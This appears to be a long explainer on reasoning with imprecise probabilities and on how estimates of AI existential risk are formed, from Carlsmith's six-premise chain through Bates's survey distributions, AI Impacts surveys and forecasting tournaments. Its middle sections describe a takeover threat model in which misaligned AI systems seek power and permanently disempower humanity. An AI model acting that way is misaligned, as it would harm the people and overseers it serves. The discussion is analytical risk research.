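Suppose a city is deciding whether to protect itself against the breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Without defences, a breakup would do $100 billion of damage. Low defences cost $10 billion and would halve the damage, and high defences cost $40 billion and would prevent it. The probability of a breakup has a range of 10 to 80%. If the probability is *p*, the expected costs in billions of dollars are 100*p* with no defences, 10 + 50*p* with low defences, and 40 with high defences.

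| Option | Expected cost at 10% | At 45% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | $10 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion |
| Low defences | $15 billion | $32.5 billion | $50 billion |
| High defences | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |

A worst-case rule picks the option whose highest expected cost within the range is lowest. The highest expected costs of the three options are $80 billion, $50 billion and $40 billion. High defences have the $40 billion figure, so the city builds them.

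A permissive rule, like the one proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. Doing nothing is best below 20%, low defences are best from 20 to 60%, and high defences are best above 60%. The city's range includes probabilities in all three regions, so the rule allows all three options. It excludes only options that are not best at any probability in the set, such as paying $50 billion for the same high defences.

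The third method is to average. The midpoint of the range is 45%, and at that probability low defences are the cheapest.

None of these rules is obviously right. Under the worst-case rule, the lower end of the range has no effect on this decision, so the city would build high defences even if the range were 0 to 80%. The permissive rule doesn't help the city choose. The midpoint rule does, but Elga objects that it defeats the purpose of having a range. If it is a mistake to have a credence of exactly 45%, it seems just as odd to be required to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45.

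The choice of rule matters less when the range is narrow. If research narrowed the city's range to 30–50%, low defences would be best at every probability in that range, and the city would choose them under all three rules.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities. He imagines offering this person two bets on the same event, one straight after the other. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, learns nothing between them, and cares only about money. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

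Somebody with a single probability *p* will always take at least one of the two bets. The expected gain from Bet A is 15 − 25*p*, which is positive if *p* is below 60%. The expected gain from Bet B is 25*p* − 10, which is positive if *p* is above 40%. Every probability satisfies at least one of these conditions.

For a person with a range of 10 to 80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 on Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 on Bet B. A permissive rule lets her refuse A and then refuse B. If she refuses both, she ends up with nothing, although she could see from the start that taking both would have given her $5 for certain.

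Elga considers several ways of preventing this. One is that refusing Bet A should narrow her range to 60–80%, so that she then accepts B. But by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Refusing A might instead commit her to a plan to accept B, or the two refusals might be irrational together although each is acceptable alone. Elga replies that Bet B offers her the same possible gains and losses whether or not she has refused A, so if she cares only about those, her earlier refusal should make no difference.

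Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that he missed a worst-case rule, which escapes his argument if the person using it looks ahead. She knows that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too, because B alone has a worst expected result of −$7.50. She therefore compares $5 with nothing and takes A. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga had not established his conclusion.

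Others defend a person who refuses both. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss argues that our mixed reactions to such cases are evidence for imprecise credences. She compares these cases to moral dilemmas, in which a person can also be torn between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, ranges could still be the best description of what someone believes.

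These replies seem strong enough to defend ranges as descriptions of belief, but the permissive rule still has a practical drawback. One city council might spend $20 billion on the first half of high defences, reasoning that the probability could be 80%. The next might abandon the project and leave the city unprotected, reasoning that it could be 10%. Each decision might be permissible on its own, but together they leave the city worse off than if it had never started building.

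### Learning that widens the range

Evidence can widen a range, though we would normally expect it to narrow one. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin. Let X be a statement that we don't know to be true or false, such as "Greenland's ice sheet is already certain to melt". Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever is true, X or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She hides which side is heads and tosses the coin. It lands with X facing up. How confident should we be that it landed heads?

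Before the toss, every member of our set gives heads a probability of 50%. The coin lands with X up if it lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false. If a member gives X a probability of *x*, these two cases have probabilities of *x*/2 and (1 − *x*)/2, which add up to 1/2. So when X lands face up, the member's probability of heads becomes (*x*/2)/(1/2), or *x*. If our range for X was 10 to 80%, our range for heads is now 10 to 80% too. If "not X" had landed face up, it would have been 20 to 90%.

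This widening, called dilation, happens whichever side we see. It appears to break the rule from the asteroid section that today's credence equals the average of tomorrow's possible credences. We know our exact 50% is about to become a wide range, so it seems we should already have the wide range.

Each member does obey the rule, because *x* and 1 − *x* average to 1/2. The side facing up is also relevant evidence, because someone sure of X would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and someone sure that X was false would conclude tails. We are unsure about X, so we don't know how to read this evidence, and it is reasonable for our uncertainty about X to spread to the coin. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that this kind of evidence has surprising effects on single probabilities too.

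Dilation still has an awkward consequence for decisions. Suppose we can buy a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, we expect to gain 5 cents. After looking, our lowest probability of heads is 10 or 20%, so under the worst-case rule we refuse the ticket. If we look first, we miss the expected gain of 5 cents, so it would be worth paying up to that much not to look. Elga mentions this willingness to pay to avoid information as a drawback of the rule that avoids the problem posed by his two bets.

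People with single probabilities never have this problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of their decisions. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) notes that the theorem fails for imprecise credences. He proposes instead to express the value of evidence through principles by which a person defers to what she would think if she were better informed.

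Dilation also complicates Joyce's case. If the width of a range measured the weight of evidence, seeing the coin would leave us with less evidence than before. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other may also leave us with a wide range, even though we have plenty of evidence. A wide range can therefore mean that we know little, that our evidence conflicts, or that we don't know how to interpret it.

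### Where the range should end

A person who thinks it absurd to give a probability of exactly 45% should also hesitate to give a range of exactly 10 to 80% rather than 11 to 79%. We could give a range for each endpoint, but those ranges would have exact endpoints too. Jon Williamson concludes that we should use single probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a set of probability functions is a model of belief, and a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. A model of the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. Similarly, a set can represent thin evidence or suspended judgement, and another layer might add complexity without much benefit.

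This is a fair answer if small changes to the endpoints make no difference. In our city, lowering the upper end from 80% to 79% changes nothing, but lowering it to 59% changes the choice under the worst-case rule from high defences to low ones. In the survey of tipping points, different assumptions about how to weight the experts moved the lower bound for medium warming from 36% to 16%. A city that would act at a probability of 25% would have a clear reason to act if the lower bound were 36%, but not if it were 16%.

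It is also hard to reward people for choosing good endpoints. For single probabilities, there are scoring rules under which a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports her actual credence. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses their theorem and proposes a weaker condition that a scoring rule for ranges can meet. Even a perfect rule would be of little use for the 2009 survey for now, because nobody can yet say which of the five changes warming has triggered.

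## AI catastrophe as a chain of steps: averaging over possible worlds

Reactor engineers estimate how often cores melt by splitting an accident into smaller failures and multiplying their probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took a similar approach to AI catastrophe in a report he made public in April 2021. Engineers have records of broken pumps and valves, but Carlsmith had no comparable records, so every number in his calculation is a judgement.

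In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system might seek it even though its designers never intended this. Carlsmith calls a system that would do so misaligned.

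### Six premises

His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. The credence in each assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Probability that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 31% |
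| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The six credences multiply to 5.1%. The last column, calculated from them, gives the probability that the chain breaks at each premise. For example, it breaks at the third premise if the first two are true and the third is false, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 31%. About two-thirds of the total probability is on futures in which such systems don't become feasible by 2070 or aligned ones are not much harder to build.

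Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many misaligned systems before anyone used them. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the defeat of humanity. Smaller accidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties, but he thought a world with $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI would be in serious trouble.

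### What Carlsmith meant by the numbers

These probabilities are credences, which Carlsmith called subjective and unstable. He doubted that he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. He gave numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" would communicate less and make productive disagreement harder. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that announced the report, he said the views were his own and not Open Philanthropy's.

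His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Small changes compound quickly because the credences are multiplied. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%.

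Carlsmith also had doubts about the argument as a whole. It describes a very specific future, and he suspected that visions of this type are generally wrong. And he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

Ten reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities, which ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which credences had changed. More confidence in the first premise could hardly explain the whole rise, because setting it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 7.9%.

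These figures all date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so anyone who uses the chain today should put in new numbers, especially for the first premise.

### Routes outside the chain

An AI catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system without all of the abilities Carlsmith listed might still seek power. The product of the six credences leaves out these routes, so Carlsmith agreed that it was a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. The product is a lower bound only on the probability that someone who shares his credences should assign to a catastrophe, not on the objective chance.

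Such a small addition implies that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe in only 1 or 2% of the futures where the chain breaks. Someone who put that share at 10% would reach a total of about 15%.

Other critics worry that long chains lead people to give low answers. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump's win does not by itself refute that probability, but Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. His most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances in the later ones should rise.

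Carlsmith was aware of this danger. To estimate each conditional probability in a chain, people have to suppose that the earlier premises are true and update their views accordingly, and they may not do this fully. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the result. For example, ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%.

Carlsmith replied in a comment on the *Draft report* that leaving a claim undivided has a drawback too, because it can hide how many things must happen for the claim to be true. As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

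In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. He mentions a similar complaint from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thought it more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, if lasting safety requires five independent achievements, each with a probability of 90%, the probability of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

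Someone who gets 5% from one chain and 41% from another for the same event has made a mistake in at least one of them. Comparing the two chains reveals that there is a mistake, but it does not show which of her credences to change.

### Distributions instead of single credences

Alex Bates, a health economist, objected that forecasters were ignoring their uncertainty about each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a 2022 forecasting contest, Bates used a distribution for each step. The Future Fund, the philanthropic organisation that ran the contest, put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

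Bates asked readers of three websites for the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, and 42 people answered. The product of the average answers was 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, a computer separately picked an answer to each of the six questions at random from all the respondents, then multiplied the six answers.

About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure for the risk was 1.6%, but Bates stressed that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

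Most of the forecasts are low because a single low answer makes the product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%. As titotal notes, multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce a lognormal curve, like those for meltdown frequencies, so the mean is above the median.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

Suppose there are three urns, each with 1,000 balls. One urn contains 1 black ball, another 10 and another 800. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it. The probability of black is 0.1%, 1% or 80%, depending on the urn. We can summarise these three probabilities in several ways:

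| Summary | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.1% + 1% + 80%) / 3 | 27% |
| Median | The middle value | 1% |
| Geometric mean | The cube root of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.8 | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | The same with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then converted back to a probability | 3.3% |

A person who has to bet on black should use the mean. The urns hold 3,000 balls in all, 811 of them black, and each ball is equally likely to be drawn. If she sells one ticket per round for 3.3 cents, and each ticket pays $1 when the ball is black, she will collect about $100 over 3,000 rounds and pay out about $811.

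This holds for a single draw too, because the lower figures conflict with the rules of probability. The probability of picking the third urn *and* drawing a black ball from it is 1/3 × 80%, or about 27%. The overall probability of drawing a black ball must be at least that high, so it cannot be 3.3%.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and it fails the same test. If 5% of the weight is on worlds where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. Someone who holds this distribution therefore can't consistently have a credence of 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%.

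Bates argued that "means are misleading" by comparison with the search for aliens, where Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same sampling method. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The expected number is five billion, but finding no aliens would be no surprise. This is correct, but the mean that misleads here is an average number of civilisations, not a probability. The probability that we are alone is 50%, which is also a mean, taken over 0% if the coin landed heads and 100% if it landed tails.

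Uncertainty about each step's probability does not lower the mean either. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are low, but the mean of all four is 25%, which is the product of the two average probabilities, 50% × 50%.

Bates's figure fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because the second calculation reversed the order of averaging and multiplying. Both calculations used the geometric mean of odds, but the first averaged the answers to each question before multiplying. With the arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference when the draws are independent, and the result is about 9.7% either way.

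The independent draws caused a further problem by lowering the mean. If an optimist gives each of the six steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 95%, their overall probabilities are one in a million and 74%, with a mean of 37%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.1%, because nearly every mixture contains some of the optimist's answers. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlations between a person's answers. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a mean of about 17%, nearly twice the mean for the mixed forecasts.

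### Pooling the opinions of several people

Averaging odds makes more sense when the numbers are different people's opinions. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, and the geometric mean of those odds corresponds to a probability of 9.1%. Both forecasters then see evidence that is nine times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by nine, raising their probabilities to 8.3% and 90%.

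If we pool these new opinions by odds, we get 47%, which is also what we get by updating the pooled 9.1% directly. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. The mean of the original opinions is 25.5%, which updates to 75%, but the mean of the two new opinions is only 49%.

The right answer is 75% for one person who is undecided between the two views. Such evidence was more likely under the view that gave a catastrophe a 50% chance, so she also raises her weight on that view from 50% to 82%. Someone who runs a panel and always weights its members equally does not make this adjustment. Pooling by odds is a defensible way for her to keep the panel's answer consistent, provided that its members are about equally skilled and have thought carefully about the question.

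It is less suitable for a quick survey, because one extreme answer can change the result a lot. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled probability 0%, whatever the other answers were. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. Leaving out the most extreme answers to each question raised the headline estimate from 1.6% to about 7%.

Most of the 5,000 forecasts were also mixtures that no respondent had given. Bates had also asked respondents for their overall probability, and pooling those answers gave 23%. If people misjudge long chains, as Bates could argue, their overall answers may be less reliable than their answers about each step. But 1.6% would then be a proposed correction to the respondents' opinions rather than a summary of them.

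### Three models of AI

The weights can also belong to one person who is undecided between different accounts of AI. Suppose she considers three:

- AI rapidly improves itself and gains technology that nobody can resist, so catastrophe is almost certain.
- AI becomes powerful slowly, and early accidents lead to effective controls, which leaves a 1% risk.
- Talk of powerful AI is mostly hype, and the risk is about one in a trillion.

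If she gives these models weights of 5%, 70% and 25%, the averaging formula from the first section gives

0.05 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 5.7%.

The first model, which she considers least likely, supplies 88% of the total. If bad news about computer security doubles the risk in the second model, her credence in catastrophe rises only from 5.7% to 6.4%. If a good argument halves her weight on the first model, and the other two gain that weight in proportion to what they already have, her credence falls to 3.2%. Because her credence depends so heavily on one model, she has good reason to remember the whole distribution and not only the 5.7%.

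The median is 1% here. The weighted geometric mean is 0.004%, but it depends heavily on the third model. If the risk in that model were one in a million instead of one in a trillion, the geometric mean would rise to 0.13%, about 30 times as much. That change should not affect her bets on a catastrophe, and it has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean.

### The humble cosmologist

A thought experiment about a humble cosmologist makes the mean look much less sensible. A journalist asks him for the probability that our universe is a computer simulation and that its makers will shut it down. He says he has no idea. When she presses him for numbers, he expresses his ignorance by spreading his probability evenly over 100 orders of magnitude. He gives 1% to the risk being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% to it being between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to 1% for between 10% and 100%. The next day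 her newspaper reports the mean of this distribution, saying that a famous cosmologist puts the chance of shutdown at 1 in 230.

Her arithmetic is correct. If the weight within each slice is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average risk in the top slice is 39%, so it contributes 1% × 39%, or 0.39%. The next slice contributes a tenth as much, and all 100 slices together give an average risk of 0.43%, or 1 in 230, while the median is 10⁻⁵⁰.

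Suppose he can use a machine that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If the risk of a shutdown is 1 in 230, using the machine improves humanity's chances of survival, but most people would think he was mad to switch it on.

The fault is in his prior, the distribution he started with, rather than in the averaging. He gave a 1% chance to the risk being at least 10%, which commits him to an overall probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If that seems absurd to him, he does not really have 1% confidence in the top slice, and assigned it 1% only because he gave every slice the same weight.

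As in the problem of the cubes, the answer depends on which distribution is chosen to represent ignorance, and none of the options is neutral. With 10⁻¹⁰ as the lowest possible risk, the same method would have given 1 in 23. With 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have given about 1 in 2,300. Equal weight on every probability from 0 to 1 would have given 1 in 2.

titotal describes a less exotic version of the mistake. A man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%. A person can know very little about an event and still have good reason to think it very unlikely, since most of the disasters one could describe never happen.

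One could also keep the cosmologist's credence at 1 in 230 but reject the rule that he should use the machine. That would be a view about how to act on small probabilities.

By the same test, the 5.7% from the person with three models of AI is reasonable if she has reasons for putting 5% on near-certain catastrophe. If she chose 5% because anything lower felt overconfident, she has made the cosmologist's mistake. Averaging cannot supply that 5%, the weight that most affects her answer, just as it cannot supply the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. Carlsmith at least gave reasons for each of his credences, which other people can examine and reject.

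### What a world with a 1% risk contains

Bates wrote of worlds where the risk of catastrophe is below 3%, and in the second model of AI there is a world where it is 1%. It is unclear what a 1% risk could be in a possible world in Lewis's sense, because such a world is complete and so either contains a catastrophe or does not.

The probability could be an objective chance, but nobody knows a law from which to derive one for AI, and none of these models supplies one.

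More plausibly, "a world with a 1% risk" is a coarse description that fits many complete worlds. Powerful AI arrives slowly in all of them, but they differ in many other ways, and the worlds with a catastrophe have 1% of the total weight. The 1% is then another credence, this time conditional on the description.

On this reading, the distribution of risk depends on how finely we describe the future. Here are three descriptions that fit a person whose overall credence in a catastrophe is 10%:

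| How she groups the possible worlds | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group with a risk of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% of the weight on a group with a 2% risk, 10% on a group with an 82% risk | 10% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Complete worlds, each with a risk of 0 or 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Only the mean is the same in every row. "We probably live in a low-risk world" is true only of the last two rows, but her probability of a catastrophe is the same in all three. So it is not good news in itself that most of the weight is on low-risk worlds.

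The worlds in Bates's simulation are even harder to interpret, because each combines answers from a survey. Suppose every respondent gives a 50% probability that people could contain a misaligned AI. They might all think containment depends on luck, or each might be undecided between thinking it is easy and thinking it is impossible. Their answers would be identical in both cases, with no spread. The spread in Bates's data shows how much respondents disagree with one another, not how much the risk varies between the possibilities each respondent considers.

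Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. This is good advice if the two kinds of world differ in some fact that research could discover, such as how hard it is to control a very capable system. But they may differ in something that people can still change. Suppose a catastrophe is likely if careless companies can build powerful AI and unlikely if only careful ones can. A government that waited to find out which of these worlds it was in would miss its chance to stop careless companies from building powerful AI.

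## AI catastrophe in surveys and tournaments: a spread of opinions, and whether it can be tested

Carlsmith worked out his 5% credence from his own answers to six questions. Many of the figures quoted in public debate are instead the median answer of a large group to a single question.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. To see how much the wording matters, they gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction:

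| Event in the question | People asked | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so nobody can coherently think it more probable. Each respondent saw only one version, so none of them made that mistake, but the group's median was twice as high for the special case. The last column shows that a small difference in the answers produced this result. People tend to answer in round numbers, and moving a few per cent of them from 5% to 10% is enough to double the median.

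The latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, calls for the same caution. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers had become somewhat more worried, but not by as much as the doubled median suggests. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

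Wording has larger effects on predictions of timing. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ by about 70 years. They also found that people asked to name the year when the chance for tasks would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the probabilities other people gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

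The survey's median also depends on who replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. If many unworried researchers also declined, the published median is too high.

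AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to doubt that this effect is large. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very capable machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already strongly worried about AI. It doesn't rule out other differences between the 15% who responded and the 85% who didn't.

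### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better answers by having forecasters debate each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and took 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of forecasting and discussion, as Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that experts, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who know how to predict, would together converge on good estimates.

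The tournament's participants still disagreed at the end. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although there were prizes for persuading others.

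These medians can't be compared directly with the 5% and 10% from AI Impacts, because the tournament asked only about extinction and only up to 2100. Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as "catastrophic harm", and experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing such harm within five years.

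The most worrying effect of wording appeared in a separate survey of the public, run alongside the tournament. Some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts already had settled views. AI Impacts similarly argues that rounding can't easily explain its survey's median of 5%, since someone whose real answer is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to use whole numbers would write 0% or 1%.

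### What the distribution is over

As with Bates's survey, the spread of such answers shows how much people disagree, not how unsure any of them is. The median may not be anyone's opinion. If five members of a ten-person panel say 1% and the other five say 19%, the median is 10%.

The medians of a group's probabilities may not add up as probabilities should. Suppose three people divide the risk between accidents and misuse. One gives 10% to accidents and 0% to misuse, another gives the reverse, and the third gives 0% to both. The median is 0% for each cause but 10% for the two combined, and no single person could coherently hold those three credences. The means (3.3%, 3.3% and 6.7%) do add up.

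The 95% interval around the AI experts' median forecast of 3% runs from 0.49% to 10%. The institute calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel and measuring how much their medians varied. The interval therefore measures how much the median depends on which experts took part. With ten thousand experts it would be very narrow, even if they disagreed just as much.

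How widely people disagree depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% band. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked the original question to 241 AI models from 33 developers, and their answers clustered much more tightly around 10% than those of human researchers. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including reports of these surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

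The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same experts about AI repeatedly, often with nearer deadlines. They disagree too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that one quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter 30%, that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

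A share of people can easily be mistaken for a probability, as happened with one result from this panel. Its members predicted how many of their colleagues would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average prediction was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after critics, including titotal, pointed out the mistake. The prediction would still be 23% if every member were certain that progress would be slow but expected 23% of the others to choose the rapid scenario.

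### Calibration and scores

Surveys show what people think. To find out whether their probabilities are any good, we have to compare them with what happens.

A forecaster is calibrated if her predictions come true about as often as her stated probabilities imply. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a letter on the philosophy of probability, the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani reproduces the blogger Scott Alexander's published record for 2019. Of the 37 predictions Alexander made with 80% confidence, 31 came true, as did 16 of the 17 he made with 90% confidence. Both results are close to what a calibrated forecaster would expect.

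Calibration is not enough, though. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score for one forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better and 0 is perfect.

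Both rules are *proper*, meaning that they reward a forecaster for stating her real credence. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If her credence is *q* and she states *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If something happens that a forecaster had called impossible, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

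Neither rule is much use for judging a single forecast of extinction. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If we are still here in 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will score only slightly better than the experts' 3%. Someone who thought the two figures equally credible beforehand should then be 50.7% confident in the lower one. So any test has to use the same people's forecasts about other things.

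Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions can now be checked. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. If that figure is right, it suggests they underestimated how fast AI would improve, but one missed question cannot show whether they also underestimated the danger.

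### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases don't help estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because of the reference class problem, though they accept that this problem is worse for some forecasts than others. Insurers who choose different groups of drivers might get accident rates that differ by 20%, which is good enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn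 from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

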